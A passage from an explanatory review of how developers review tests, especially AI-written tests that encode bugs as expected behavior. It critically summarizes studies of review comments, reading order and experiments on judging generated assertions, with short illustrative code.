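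With all six projects, the estimated jump was 0.283 (p = 0.537). If adoption had no effect, chance alone would produce a jump at least that large more than half the time. Sun and colleagues then repeated the analysis without VSCode because its review pattern differed sharply from the others. The estimated jump was 0.329 (p = 0.007), and the trend after adoption hardly changed.

The two estimates are close. A jump of 0.283 multiplies the odds ratio by 1.33, and a jump of 0.329 multiplies it by 1.39. Removing VSCode mainly made the estimate more precise. VSCode had only 236 comments on test files in its whole history, so it must have had many periods with very few or none, and an odds ratio based on so few comments can vary widely. That is a reasonable argument for leaving the project out, but the researchers decided to exclude it after seeing how unusual it was, and the significant result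 rests on five projects. They report the results both with and without VSCode.

Because the projects varied so much, Sun and colleagues also examined each one separately. For each pull request that changed tests, they calculated the share of changed test files that drew a comment and the number of comments per changed test file, then took the median of each measure for every 30-day period. Both medians dropped at adoption in Pandas and Spark, and they kept falling in Spark. In Flink, VSCode and TensorFlow, the medians were at or near zero before and after adoption. A median of zero means that nobody commented on a test file in at least half of the pull requests that changed tests. It cannot fall further, so these three projects offer little evidence either way. In TensorFlow, however, the share of test-changing pull requests with no comment on the tests rose after adoption, as it did in Pandas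 and Spark.

Sun and colleagues make a stronger claim in the abstract, where they write that adopting GitHub Actions "triggered a sharp pivot toward production code" and that the measures for test files then reached a median of zero. They mention that projects differed, but not that the combined shift wasn't significant until they excluded a project, or that three of the six projects had medians near zero from the start. Their detailed results support only the narrower conclusion that comments on tests became less frequent in two projects around the time of adoption.

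Even there, automated testing may not be the cause. The study has no comparison group of similar projects that kept their existing tools. Adopting GitHub Actions also doesn't always mean starting to run tests automatically. Many projects moved to it from another CI service, and a first configuration file may have nothing to do with testing. Wessel, Vargovich and colleagues (2022), in *GitHub Actions*, give the example of Gammapy, an astronomy package that adopted an action for welcoming new contributors. Sun and colleagues suggest that teams worked on their tests to prepare for the switch. If so, reviewers may have commented on tests unusually often just before adoption, and a return to normal would look like a decline.

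Wessel and colleagues applied a similar method to 662 projects. Comments on accepted pull requests fell by about 2% when projects adopted GitHub Actions, then rose by roughly 0.6% a month. Comments on rejected ones rose by about 3%, then fell by nearly 2% a month. These results don't suggest that reviewers generally stop discussing accepted changes after adoption. But the study didn't separate test files from production files, so it can't show whether the discussion moves away from tests.

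### Which files reviewers turn to first

Reviewers who start with production code may have less time and patience left for the tests. Sun and colleagues estimated how often reviewers start there by checking where the first comment fell in 6,166 pull requests that changed both production and test files and had at least one comment on either. The first comment was on a test file in 25.7% of them, and this share barely changed after projects adopted GitHub Actions (25.4% before, 26.0% after). The first comment was less likely to be on a test file when the changes to production code were larger.

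The 26% figure is weaker evidence about reading order than it seems. Test files received 24% of all comments across the mixed pull requests in the study, so the first comment was about as likely to fall on a test as any other comment. This would be expected even if reviewers had no particular order in mind. The alphabetical file list probably also affects the figure, because it puts many production files ahead of their tests.

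*Not One to Rule Them All* (Bouraffa, Brandt and colleagues, 2025) examined the whole sequence of one reviewer's first-round comments on each of 23,241 pull requests in 100 Java and Python projects. In 44.6% of the pull requests, the reviewer departed from alphabetical file order at least once. Of these non-alphabetical reviews, 4,059 covered both test and production files, and in 1,188 of those (29%) the reviewer finished commenting on the tests before commenting on any production code.

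The 29% figure leaves out reviews in alphabetical order, which are the majority, so it doesn't show that 29% of reviewers prefer to start with tests. Some of the remaining reviews also fit the test-first pattern by accident. If a reviewer comments once on a file under `src/main` and once on a file under `src/test`, the only non-alphabetical order puts the test first, whatever the reviewer's reason for it. Bouraffa and colleagues did not calculate how often this happens, but they found that in non-alphabetical reviews with comments on three or more files, the order tended on average toward production code first.

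Developers' own accounts also suggest that only a minority start with tests. Of the twelve developers Spadini and colleagues interviewed, three said they begin with tests and seven with production code. In *Breaking the Alphabet*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) asked 1,355 developers how they work through a pull request with several files. About 42% follow the alphabetical list, and many others start with the files they consider most important. Only 5.8% go by file type, which could mean reading tests either first or last. One respondent uses a filter to "hide unimportant parts such as tests, styles, or documentation" and concentrate on the core logic.

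### Reading that leaves no comment

A reviewer who works out every expected value, finds them all correct and approves the change may leave no comment on the tests. The record then looks the same as if the reviewer had never opened the file. The low numbers for test files could therefore mean that reviewers skip tests, that they read them and find little to object to, or a mix of the two. A comment on a test file does not show that anyone checked the assertion either, because it may concern only a variable's name.

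Spadini and colleagues also excluded reviews without comments, as did Sun and colleagues. This makes sense for comparing discussions, but it raises every percentage. In the 138 Java projects that Fregnan and colleagues studied, only 26,685 of 219,476 pull requests (12%) received a review comment from a person.

Sun and colleagues kept about a third of the pull requests they collected from the six GitHub projects. In the pull requests they kept, including those without production code, 28% of the changed test files drew a comment. If the excluded pull requests changed test files as often as the others, and none of those files drew a reviewer's comment, the share across all the collected pull requests would be roughly 9%. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because some of the excluded pull requests contained no test or production files.

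Rahman and colleagues found that files with more review comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later. They counted a file as having a hidden bug if the next pull request to touch it changed it in a commit labeled as a fix, using words such as "bug", "error" or "fail". By this definition, 57% of the files had a hidden bug, so the count almost certainly includes a lot of ordinary maintenance. Reviewers may also comment most on complicated files, which would need more fixes anyway. The result is a reason not to treat comments as proof of a thorough review, but it doesn't show that commenting is useless.

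Fregnan and colleagues ran an experiment that measured attention without relying on comments. They asked 106 participants, most of them software developers, to review a change of five files and recorded how long each file was visible on screen. The first file was visible for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. This measure can pick up reading that leads to no comments, though a file may be visible without anyone reading it.

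The researchers had also planted two bugs in the production code, one in the first file and one in the last, and swapped their positions for about half of the participants. One bug was much like the delivery shop's. The documentation promised a discount from membership level 2, but the code checked for levels above 2. This bug was found by 34 of 56 participants when its file came first and by 18 of 50 when it came last. For the other bug, a missing `break` statement, the difference was too small to rule out chance. The experiment shows that a boundary error can be easier to miss at the end of the list, where many projects' tests appear. But no participant had to judge a test, so it doesn't show how often reviewers would catch a wrong expected value.

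## What reviewers say about tests and why they pass over them

A comment on a test file may question the expected value or only ask for a clearer variable name. Spadini and colleagues read 600 comments on test files from Eclipse, OpenStack and Qt and sorted them by topic. Sun and colleagues did the same with 770 comments from their six GitHub projects, half from the year before each project adopted GitHub Actions and half from the year after.

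| Topic | What the reviewer does, for example | Gerrit | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code improvement | Suggests a better name, a simpler mock or another case | 35% | 54.8% |
| Understanding | Asks what a variable is for | 32% | 20.4% |
| Social communication | Thanks the author | 11% | 8.6% |
| Defect | Points out a wrong file path or a faulty assertion | 9% | 5.5% |
| Knowledge transfer | Links to a tool's documentation | 4% | 4.2% |

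The remaining comments, under a tenth of each sample, fit none of these topics.

### How rarely anyone questions the expected value

Spadini and colleagues also divided the topics into smaller groups. Wrong assertions made up 14% of the defect comments and 6% of the improvement comments, so the number of comments about them was roughly

600 × 0.09 × 0.14 + 600 × 0.35 × 0.06 ≈ 7.6 + 12.6 ≈ 20,

or about 3% of the sample. Some of these concerned only form. One reviewer wanted `assertTrue(equals())` replaced by `assertEqual()`, which makes the same comparison but gives a clearer message when it fails. The "understanding" comments don't add to the total, because none of them dealt specifically with assertions or other testing practices.

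Changed test files in the Gerrit data received about 1.5 comments on average, so reviewers commented on an assertion in about one of every 20 files. We don't know how many errors they missed, because nobody counted the wrong expected values in those files. If only one file in a hundred contained a wrong value, reviewers could have caught them all.

On GitHub, only 42 of the 770 comments reported a defect of any kind. Sun and colleagues quote one about an expected result, where a test required the wrong type of error. But the reviewer knew about the mistake because internal tests had flagged it, so reading the assertion may not have been enough to find it.

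Sun and colleagues suggest that GitHub reviewers tend to assume tests already work and look for ways to polish them. The low share of defect comments fits that reading, but the differences between GitHub and Gerrit are less certain. The Gerrit study had published no coding rules, so Sun and colleagues wrote their own. They counted a polite suggestion as an improvement even if it ended in a question mark, while the Gerrit coders may have counted some of those as requests for understanding. The categories were also hard to apply. In a pilot with 18 subcategories, the two GitHub coders agreed on 51% of the comments at first and 77% after six rounds.

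Defect comments fell from 28 before the adoption of GitHub Actions to 14 afterwards. Chance doesn't usually produce a drop that large in a single category, but one such difference among six categories isn't surprising. The overall distribution of topics did not change significantly (p = 0.184), so the samples don't show that automated testing changed what reviewers talk about.

Reviewers ask for missing tests more often than for changes to existing ones. In *Assessing How Developers Review Tests on GitHub*, Veloso (2022) found 11,836 reviews in 5,421 projects that asked for work on tests. Of the requests he classified, 83.7% asked for a new test and 16.3% for a change to an existing one. An agent that adds tests to every change gives reviewers less reason to ask for new ones, whether or not its tests are correct.

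### Reasons developers gave in 2018

Spadini and colleagues interviewed twelve developers, eight from companies and four from open-source projects. Their answers help explain why test files draw few comments. The interviews predate coding agents, so applying the answers to agents' tests is an inference.

Five of the twelve said that they sometimes don't look at the tests at all, because it is enough for them that a test file exists. An OpenStack developer said that the file suggests the code does its job and that reviewers trust whoever wrote it, but added, "maybe we trust too much sometimes". This shortcut made some sense when tests took effort to write, because a careless author would often have skipped them. Reviewers may keep taking it even though an agent can now produce a test file in seconds without anyone having thought about the task, which makes the file's presence much weaker evidence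 of care.

Reviewers who do read the tests mostly look for gaps and poor readability. One developer estimates how many different results a method can return, then checks whether the tests cover enough of them. The shop's three tests would satisfy this developer, since `fee` returns only 0 or 5 and the tests cover both. Agents' tests often reach high coverage, so reviewers who read this way will probably find less to object to than they did in tests written by people.

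Incentives also favor production code. An Eclipse developer said that a manager will call about a bug in production but not about one in a test. Another said that his bonus depends on getting features into production, and that people would discuss tests far more if the company punished bugs and bad practices. These incentives probably matter more now that developers use agents, which may leave less time for tests. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company. Among those who compared their work with the time before AI-assisted coding, 42% reported more frequent pressure to review faster, and 13% reported less frequent pressure.

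Three of the 2018 interviewees said that tests are hard to review because they consist almost entirely of new lines. When a diff replaces `>` with `<`, the reviewer can ask why, but a new line has no earlier version for comparison. One of the three also said that even a function for adding two numbers needs about fifteen test cases. Tests written by an agent are just as hard to review, and harder if the agent writes more of them than a person would have. An agent's edit to an old assertion is easier to review because the diff shows the previous value beside the new one.

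Half of the interviewees complained that the review tool shows too little context. A test may use a variable that the program sets in another file, and it can be hard to tell which test covers which function. Two developers deal with this by checking out the branch (copying the proposed version to their own computer) and opening it in their usual editor. One of them also runs the tests. Spadini and colleagues note that this is practical only for small code bases.

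AI tools probably make this problem easier. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 79% of the respondents who were asked about their use of AI in review said they used it to understand pull requests. Such a tool can explain which function a test exercises or where a variable gets its value. But it can't supply a requirement that nobody wrote down, and the pull request's author is now less likely to be able to help. Of the developers who made the comparison, 49% said that authors were unable to explain or justify a change more often than before, and 26% said less often.

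In 2018, reviewers usually learned the purpose of a change from the commit message or attached documents before they looked at the code. Descriptions seem to have improved since then. In the 2026 survey, 47% said descriptions lacked necessary context less often than before AI-assisted coding, and 20% said more often. However, an agent that misreads a request can repeat the mistake in its description. In a clear summary of the shop's pull request, the agent might write that orders over 50 ship free, and a reviewer who relied on that summary would find nothing wrong with the test for 50.

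The developer who complained that colleagues test what they implemented said this is why he reads production code first. He would prefer to start with the tests, but he learns too little from them about what the code should do. The same caution applies to agents' tests, because models often take expected values from faulty code. It is unknown whether agents do this more often than people, because only models wrote tests for the faulty programs in the experiments described earlier.

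### When reading tests lightly makes sense

A reviewer with half an hour has good reasons to spend most of it on production code. Customers run that code, and a wrong test of correct code will fail in CI. If a test expects buggy behavior, a reviewer who finds the bug in the production code will have to correct the test too. In the shop's pull request, a reviewer can find the bug by comparing `total > 50` with what was requested, without opening the tests.

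Skipping the tests to save time for the production code works only if the reviewer reads that code closely and doesn't relax because the tests passed. Both conditions are harder to meet with an agent's changes. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Of these, 69% agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with the code agents produce, and 38% said they rely on automated tests or CI when they review it. A reviewer who skips the tests and then skims the code because the tests passed has checked neither against the request.

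Some developers told Newman and colleagues in interviews that they had seen changes that passed their tests but were subtly wrong. In one case, an AI tool's change fixed the reported problem but broke the way most users view their mail, and the team noticed only after accepting it. In the survey, 40% said they encountered subtly incorrect code more often than before, and 26% said less often.

Reviewers also have less reason to focus on production code when a change is long and complicated, because they may then learn more from a few minutes reading the assertions than from the same time reading the code.

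### Whether trust in an author carries over to an agent

Trust in a colleague can also justify a light review. That trust usually rests on a record of good work and on the expectation that the colleague understood the task and can answer for the result. Reviewers at the company Newman and colleagues studied used to decide how closely to read a change partly based on the author's past work, seniority and expertise. Several now find this harder because they can't tell how much the named author contributed. One said that every pull request now needs the scrutiny he would once have given an intern's code.

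Reviewers could still base trust on the agent's record. A team could count how often a particular model's tests turned out to be wrong, and models write enough tests for that count to grow quickly. But the count would be out of date whenever the team switched models, and it would mostly miss fault-encoding tests, because they pass. A good record would therefore justify less trust than it seems to.

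Some reviewers may already trust agents more than people on details. Another of Newman and colleagues' interviewees said that if he knows a person wrote the code, he checks the logic of every conditional. If he checks conditionals less carefully in an agent's code, he could miss the shop's `>`. One of his colleagues also asks whether an agent's change is the right one at all, which could lead a reviewer back to the request.

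Often the only person who examines an agent's change is the one who asked for it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that this was true of 40.1% of agents' pull requests in public GitHub projects, whereas 21.5% of people's pull requests lacked an independent reviewer. The requester knows what they meant, so they may recognize a wrong expected value sooner than a colleague would, but they are also less likely to notice that their own wording was ambiguous.

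Agarwal and colleagues also found that the share of merged agent pull requests that no human reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the rate for people's pull requests. They caution that studies disagree about whether oversight is weakening, and that some of their own comparisons reverse depending on whether the person who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer. None of these figures separates test files from the rest of a pull request.

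### Recent accounts of AI-written tests

Developers are more willing to leave testing to agents than most other work. Wu and colleagues asked respondents how much autonomy they give agents in eleven activities. Testing ranked first, with 53% granting a high degree of autonomy, compared with 34% for planning. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), which surveyed 99 experienced developers, 19 respondents named writing tests as a suitable task for agents and two named it as unsuitable. One praised agents' tests "for already existing code", where an agent can most easily copy an expected value from the program.

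Others are less satisfied with AI-written tests. In interviews by Newman and colleagues, some complained that the tests can check nothing of substance or fit the code too closely. According to *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), which analyzes posts by well-known programmers, Armin Ronacher uses agents to write code but finds them poor at writing tests, though good at setting up the infrastructure that tests run on.

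In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 40% of respondents said that pull requests lacked evidence of adequate testing at least half the time. Thirty-four percent said this had become more common since AI-assisted coding and 34% said less common (p = .85), so the survey doesn't show that testing has become better or worse overall. The paper nevertheless describes problems with test quality as having lessened. The question was also about evidence of testing, and a pull request full of fault-encoding tests might seem to have plenty of it.

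More encouragingly, 63% of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they compare an agent's output with the requirements, which is the check needed to catch a fault-encoding test. But the question was about generated code in general, so someone could answer yes after trying the program and comparing its behavior with the request, without reading any assertions. The respondents were also volunteers describing their own habits, and they may have overstated how carefully they review.

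Observation gives somewhat firmer evidence that some developers read agents' work closely. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* observed 13 experienced developers at work. Nine, all working in fields they knew well, carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three others, on unfamiliar tasks, let the agent lead the implementation and paid more attention to its decisions and the program's output than to the code. A reviewer who doesn't know the field may therefore be less likely to read an assertion, and would also be less able to tell whether its expected value is right.

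Many developers want to keep the final judgment about tests. *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026) surveyed Microsoft developers about the AI systems they would like to have. Respondents wanted help with tedious test writing, but they did not want a system to add its tests to the code base automatically or evaluate its own output. One wanted AI to "ask for a lot of input before writing unit tests", especially for a new feature. Because the survey covers the tools developers want, it is only indirect evidence of how they review tests today.

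In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71% said that their reviews had shifted toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. It isn't obvious whether expected values count among those concerns. The 5 in the shop's test looks like a detail that a busy reviewer would leave to automated checks, but whether it is right depends entirely on what the shop intended.

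## Experiments on telling right generated tests from wrong ones

A reviewer who reads every assertion may still misjudge some of them. In an experiment, researchers plant the faults or check each assertion beforehand, so they can count how often people accept a wrong test or reject a right one. They can't get this count from review records, because nobody knows which of the tests in them are wrong.

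### Tests generated from faulty code

The experiment closest to ordinary test review took place in December 2016, before language models wrote tests. Honfi and Micskei recruited 54 graduate students from a course on software testing, more than half of whom had worked in industry for at least six months. Thirty examined a class from NBitcoin, a Bitcoin library, and 24 examined a class for counting combinations and permutations from Math.NET, a mathematics library. The researchers planted three faults in each project and generated tests from the faulty code with IntelliTest, a Microsoft tool that copies expected values from the code's output, so some of the tests expected faulty results.

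Each student had about an hour to mark 15 tests as right or wrong, three for each of five methods. A web page showed each test next to a comment describing what the method should do. The students could also read the rest of the project, run the tests and step through the code with a debugger.

Honfi and Micskei (2019), in *Classifying generated white-box tests*, a longer version of the study, illustrate the task with a function that should add up a given number of entries in a list, beginning at a given position. Rewritten in Python, without its error handling, the function and two generated tests look like this:

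```python
def calculate_sum(start, number, a):
    total = 0
    for i in range(start, start + number - 1):
        total += a[i]
    return total

assert calculate_sum(0, 0, [4, 5, 6, 7, 8]) == 0
assert calculate_sum(0, 4, [4, 5, 6, 7, 8]) == 15
```

Both assertions pass. The sum of no entries is 0, so the first assertion is right. The first four entries add up to 22, but the loop stops one entry early and returns 15, which the tool copied into the second assertion. Anyone who adds the four numbers can see the error, but running the test won't reveal it.

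The tests the students judged were harder than this example. The median student misjudged 33% of the fault-encoding tests and 25% of the correct ones. Only two of the 54 students, one in each project, judged all 15 tests correctly, and at least one student misjudged every test.

| Average result | NBitcoin | Math.NET |
|---|---|---|
| Fault-encoding tests marked wrong | 76.7% | 59.7% |
| Correct tests marked right | 80.0% | 77.1% |
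| Time per test | 147 seconds | 114 seconds |

More than half of the NBitcoin group found every fault-encoding test, so the overall median of 33% describes neither project well. The location of the faults may explain some of the difference. In NBitcoin they were in the class the students were examining, while in Math.NET they were in other classes called by that class. Reviewers of an agent's pull request can face the same difficulty if its tests record the effect of a bug in a file outside the diff. But the projects also differed in subject and kinds of fault, and each had only three faults, so one unusually hard fault could account for much of the gap.

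Several of the most misjudged tests concerned behavior that the comments left out. One Math.NET test used inputs that a check at the start of a function should have caught. The comment didn't mention the check, though it follows from the definition of the binomial coefficient (the number of ways to choose k items from n), and many students accepted the faulty result. Other students rejected correct tests. One such test expected the factorial of 171 to be positive infinity, which the library uses for numbers too large for it to represent, but the students probably expected an error. In NBitcoin, most students misjudged a test that rightly expected an exception, because only another method's comment implied that one should occur.

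Exceptions complicate the task because a fault can make the code return a wrong value, raise an exception where none should occur, raise the wrong exception, or fail to raise one at all. According to Honfi and Micskei, IntelliTest treats exceptions from inside the tested class as expected, and EvoSuite, a similar tool for Java, does so for every exception it detects. The resulting test passes, so the reviewer has to know whether the call should have failed. This also matters for tests written by language models, since a large share of the fault-encoding tests that Charoosaei and colleagues collected expected an exception.

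Years of programming made no clear difference to how many fault-encoding tests the students found. Students with one to two years of work experience accepted fewer correct tests than those with less than six months (73% versus 84%). The researchers chose these two groups because they were the largest and didn't adjust for that choice, so the result is only a hint that experience may make people more suspicious without making them more accurate.

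At about two minutes per test, a pull request with 30 new tests would take an hour to check. The students became faster as they learned the code, and reviewers who already know a project would probably start out faster. Some students spent only seconds on the last few tests, perhaps because they knew the code by then or were tired.

The 2019 version added two projects and brought the total to 106 students. Honfi and Micskei report a median misclassification rate of 20% across all tests. This rate combines errors on correct tests with errors on fault-encoding ones, so although it looks better than the earlier figures, it doesn't show that students caught more faults. If three of the 15 tests encoded a fault, for example, a student who approved everything unread would also have a 20% error rate. The 2017 figures, which separate the two kinds of error, are therefore more useful for judging what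 review catches, even though they come from half as many students.

The students had an advantage over most reviewers because they knew that some tests might be wrong and had no other task. But they didn't know the code, and they found the generated tests hard to read, with variables called `assetMoney`, `assetMoney1` and `assetMoney2`. Language models usually choose clearer names, which should make their tests easier to follow. Clearer names wouldn't make up for a rule missing from the documentation, though, and one student named "deciding whether a test is OK or wrong when it tests an unspecified case" as a difficulty.

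### Invariants and crowd workers

Two earlier studies found similar problems with other kinds of assertion and other participants. *Understanding User Understanding*, by Staats, Hong and colleagues, tested 30 students at two Korean universities in 2012. The assertions were program invariants, conditions that should hold whenever a program reaches a certain point, such as that a stack never contains more items than it has room for. The tool Daikon monitors a program as it runs and proposes conditions that have held so far. Some of them held only because of the inputs used, so a person has to remove those before using the rest as test oracles.

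The students judged invariants for three small Java classes. Average error rates on incorrect invariants ranged from 26.1% to 58.6%. Average error rates on correct invariants ranged from 9.1% to 31.7% according to the abstract, or to 39.8% according to the introduction. Nimmer and Ernst had earlier concluded that incorrect invariants were fairly easy to remove, but their participants had a program-checking tool.

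Staats and colleagues found no strong correlation between accuracy and the complexity of the code, the form of the invariants, or the students' grades and experience. People who did well on the difficult invariants also tended to do well overall, so the variation wasn't just luck, but a team couldn't have used anything the researchers measured to decide in advance whom to trust with the task.

In *CrowdOracles* (2013), Pastore, Mariani and Fraser asked whether people recruited online could tell right generated tests from wrong ones. They used EvoSuite to generate tests from faulty versions of Java classes and posted the tests on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people complete small tasks for pay. One test created an empty stack and asserted that it was not empty. The workers saw the test and the classes' documentation. For each assertion, they could answer that it was right, that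 it should be removed, that it was wrong and in need of correction, or that the documentation was too incomplete to tell.

Qualified workers could do well when the tests and documentation were clear, and those who spotted a wrong assertion could usually correct it. To qualify, workers had to score at least 60 out of 100 on three sample tests. In the main trial, 50 assertions concerned Java's well-documented `Stack` class and only seven came from real bugs in libraries with more complicated interfaces, so the study provides much more evidence about easy cases than hard ones.

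The option to call the documentation incomplete is a useful part of the design. The students in Hungary could only mark a test right or wrong, or skip it, which nobody did. A reviewer who doesn't know whether an order of exactly 50 should ship free has no basis for either answer. If the reviewer had to choose anyway, a wrong answer would look like an error of judgment when the cause was a missing requirement.

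### Assertions written by language models

Kaufman and Murali ran the most direct experiment on assertions written by language models. They analyzed answers from 86 Python programmers recruited through universities and software companies in the United States. Two thirds were professional developers. The programmers judged postconditions for 26 short functions from HumanEval, a collection of programming exercises. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the postconditions for an earlier study. For each function, the researchers chose one correct and one incorrect postcondition, leaving out trivial ones and those with syntax errors.

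Each programmer saw a function with its description and one postcondition, sometimes with a comment explaining the postcondition. They assumed the function was correct, judged whether the postcondition was correct, and rated how completely it captured the function's behavior. They also rated their confidence from 0 to 5. A postcondition counted as correct if it held for every valid input and its correct result, and as incorrect otherwise.

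The programmers recognized 73.9% of the correct postconditions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. The odds of a right answer were about 2.9 times as high for correct postconditions, although the share of right answers was only 1.5 times as high. Tossing a coin would have caught about as many of the incorrect postconditions, but it would also have rejected about half of the correct ones, while the programmers rejected only 26% of them. A rejection was therefore some evidence that a postcondition was incorrect.

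The programmers' confidence gave almost no indication of whether their judgments were right. It averaged about 4 out of 5 for both right and wrong judgments, and for both correct and incorrect postconditions. In contrast, the students who judged IntelliTest's tests reported widely varying levels of confidence.

Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that experience with programming, Python, assertions or language models predicted accuracy, so a team can't assume that assigning a senior developer will solve the problem. But the functions were short exercises, so the experiment couldn't measure how much knowing a company's customers or code base helps in real reviews.

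Programmers took 123 seconds on average to reject an incorrect postcondition and 97 seconds to accept one. For correct postconditions the times hardly differed, at 103 seconds to accept and 108 to reject. This fits the idea that reviewers have to find an input that breaks an assertion before they reject it, but can accept it as soon as they stop looking. The difference doesn't show that telling reviewers to slow down would help, because people who have begun to see a problem may spend extra time confirming it.

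### Two functions with opposite results

The gap was widest for `common`, a function that takes two lists and returns the elements they share, sorted and without duplicates. In these two postconditions, `l1` and `l2` are the lists and `ret` is the result:

```python
# correct
assert (all(i in l1 and i in l2 for i in ret)
        and ret == sorted(set(ret)))

# incorrect
assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1
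                      if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
```

Of the programmers who saw the correct version, 92% accepted it, but only 10% of those who saw the incorrect version rejected it. The incorrect version's error appears when the first list contains a duplicate. For example, if the lists are [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1]. The assertion goes through the first list and keeps both 1s, because 1 occurs exactly once in the result. It then compares [1] with [1, 1] and fails. The expression `ret.count(value) == 1` looks like a check for duplicates, but it checks the result, which is the wrong list.

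Even the correct version of the assertion would pass if the function always returned an empty list, because there would be no element to check. It still meets the experiment's definition of correct, since it never rejects a right result. Barr and colleagues would call it complete but unsound. The accuracy figures therefore don't measure how well people notice that an assertion lets wrong results through, which is the main danger with fault-encoding tests.

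The programmers' ratings of completeness only weakly address this danger. They correlated with a separate measure of how many bugs each correct postcondition could detect, but the coefficient was 0.18, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Kaufman and Murali conclude that developers can gauge relative completeness, but with a correlation this low, a reviewer who relied on such an impression would often rank a weak assertion above a strong one.

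The result was reversed for `match_parens`, which checks whether two strings of parentheses can be joined, in either order, so that every parenthesis is matched. Programmers rejected the incorrect postcondition 82% of the time but accepted the correct one only 18% of the time. The table shows these two functions and three others that the researchers chose for a follow-up study.

| Function | Incorrect version rejected | Correct version accepted |
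|---|---|---|
| `common` | 10.0% | 92.3% |
| `has_close_elements` | 17.6% | 76.9% |
| `choose_num` | 60% | 61.1% |
| `any_int` | 75.0% | 82.4% |
| `match_parens` | 82.4% | 18.2% |

A general tendency to trust assertions can't explain the last row. The wording of each assertion seems to matter at least as much, since it can lead people to accept a wrong assertion or reject a right one. However, each postcondition received only about 14 judgments on average, so 10% may be a single person in ten. The researchers also picked `common` and `match_parens` because their results were extreme, and repeating the experiment would probably produce smaller gaps for both.

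### How developers reason about an assertion

To find out why people succeeded or failed, Kaufman and Murali asked ten other developers to think aloud while judging postconditions for the five functions in the table. Each developer saw three incorrect and two correct postconditions, all with accurate comments. In 31 of the 50 cases, they started with the description or comment and then read the code to confirm it. The researchers identified five strategies, which developers often combined:

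- comparing the parts of the assertion with the parts of the function or its description;
- following the data through the assertion step by step;
- trying an example that the assertion should accept;
- trying an example that might make it fail;
- relying on a feeling that it looked right or wrong.

Comparing an assertion with the description part by part works when the assertion leaves something out. The function `any_int` should confirm that three numbers are all integers and that one is the sum of the others, and one developer saw immediately that the check for integers was missing. The comparison can fail on an assertion like the incorrect one for `common`. The description calls for sorted, unique and common elements, and the assertion seems to cover all three with `sorted`, a count of 1 and a check against the second list. A reader who stops there will accept it. To find the error, the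 reader has to try an example with a duplicate in the first list.

The developers tried examples that might break an assertion mostly after they had already become suspicious of it. They had tried such an example in 18 of the 29 cases where they judged a postcondition incorrect, and in 14 of those 18 it confirmed an earlier impression. If a wrong assertion doesn't look suspicious, developers may therefore never try the example that would expose it.

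Intuition played a part in 12 of the 50 judgments, and seven of those were wrong, compared with four of the other 38. People may fall back on intuition when an assertion is difficult, so the comparison doesn't prove that intuition caused the errors. Still, a reviewer who can't explain why an expected value is right has a good reason to work through an example.

The ten developers judged 39 of the 50 cases correctly (78%). Participants in the main experiment would have scored about 56% on the same functions with the same proportion of incorrect postconditions. Explaining each step to an observer may have made the developers more careful, but they were also different people, there were only ten of them, and all of them had accurate comments. We therefore can't attribute the difference to thinking aloud, though it is a reason to doubt that 49% is the most that people can achieve.

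### Explanations beside the assertion

Language models can easily explain their own tests, and Kaufman and Murali preregistered the hypothesis that such explanations would help reviewers. They prepared five versions of each postcondition, one with no comment and four with different kinds of comment. An exact comment matched the postcondition, an over-specified comment added a condition, an under-specified comment left one out, and an incorrect comment added one condition and left out another.

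Comments gave no significant benefit overall, and even exact ones weren't significantly better than none. Programmers spent longer when there was an exact comment (115 seconds against 94), perhaps because they compared it with the assertion, but the extra time didn't make them more accurate.

Participants were less likely to answer correctly with under-specified comments than with exact ones (odds ratio 0.58, p = 0.037). For the correct postcondition of `common`, the under-specified comment described the elements as sorted and present in both lists, but omitted that they are unique. Accuracy was 54.3% with under-specified comments and 62.7% without any, though the researchers report this comparison only as an anecdote. Average confidence was higher with an under-specified comment (4.25) than without one (3.99, p = 0.005).

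The evidence that poor comments do harm is weaker than the evidence that comments in general don't help much. The researchers compared several kinds of comment without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so a result with a p-value of 0.037 could easily be due to chance. They also don't report a significant drop for incorrect comments, which one would expect to mislead people at least as much as incomplete ones.

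When a test treats a bug as correct behavior, an accurate comment on the test repeats the error, and an agent's summary of the pull request can too. An explanation helps reviewers spot such a test only if it connects the test to the original request, for instance by quoting the rule that the expected value comes from.

### How far the postcondition results carry over

The programmers in this experiment could find an error by comparing the postcondition with a function they knew was correct. A reviewer of an agent's pull request has no such function and must go back to the original request, which makes the task harder in this respect.

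Running the code on the right inputs would also have exposed the incorrect postconditions. The incorrect assertion for `common` fails when the first list contains a duplicate. In a real project, this failure would usually be a false alarm that somebody investigates, whereas a fault-encoding test keeps passing. The 49% figure therefore measures how well people spot errors in an assertion's logic, but these errors are of a different kind from the ones that review most needs to catch.

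The models were old by the time the results appeared. Kaufman and Murali expect their findings to apply to newer models because they studied human understanding, not model ability. That is plausible for a given error, but newer models make a different mix of errors. If they avoid the obvious mistakes, the remaining ones may be harder for people to find. But newer models may also write clearer assertions, which would make review easier.

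### Whether concrete examples are easier to judge

Postconditions are more abstract than most tests that agents write. The shop's mistaken rule could appear in either form:

```python
assert fee(50) == 5

assert (fee(total) == 0) == (total > 50)
```

A reviewer can reject the first line just by applying the rule "50 or more" to the number 50. The second line has to hold for every total, so the reviewer must notice that `>` should be `>=` or think of trying 50. Reviewers would probably make fewer errors with the first form, but they would have more assertions to read, since each example covers only one case.

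In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) found some support for this with a workflow called TiCoder. The user describes a function, and a language model generates several candidate programs and several tests. TiCoder runs every test on every program and picks the test that splits the programs most evenly between passing and failing. Before showing the user any code, it asks whether that test matches what they want, then discards the programs inconsistent with the answer.

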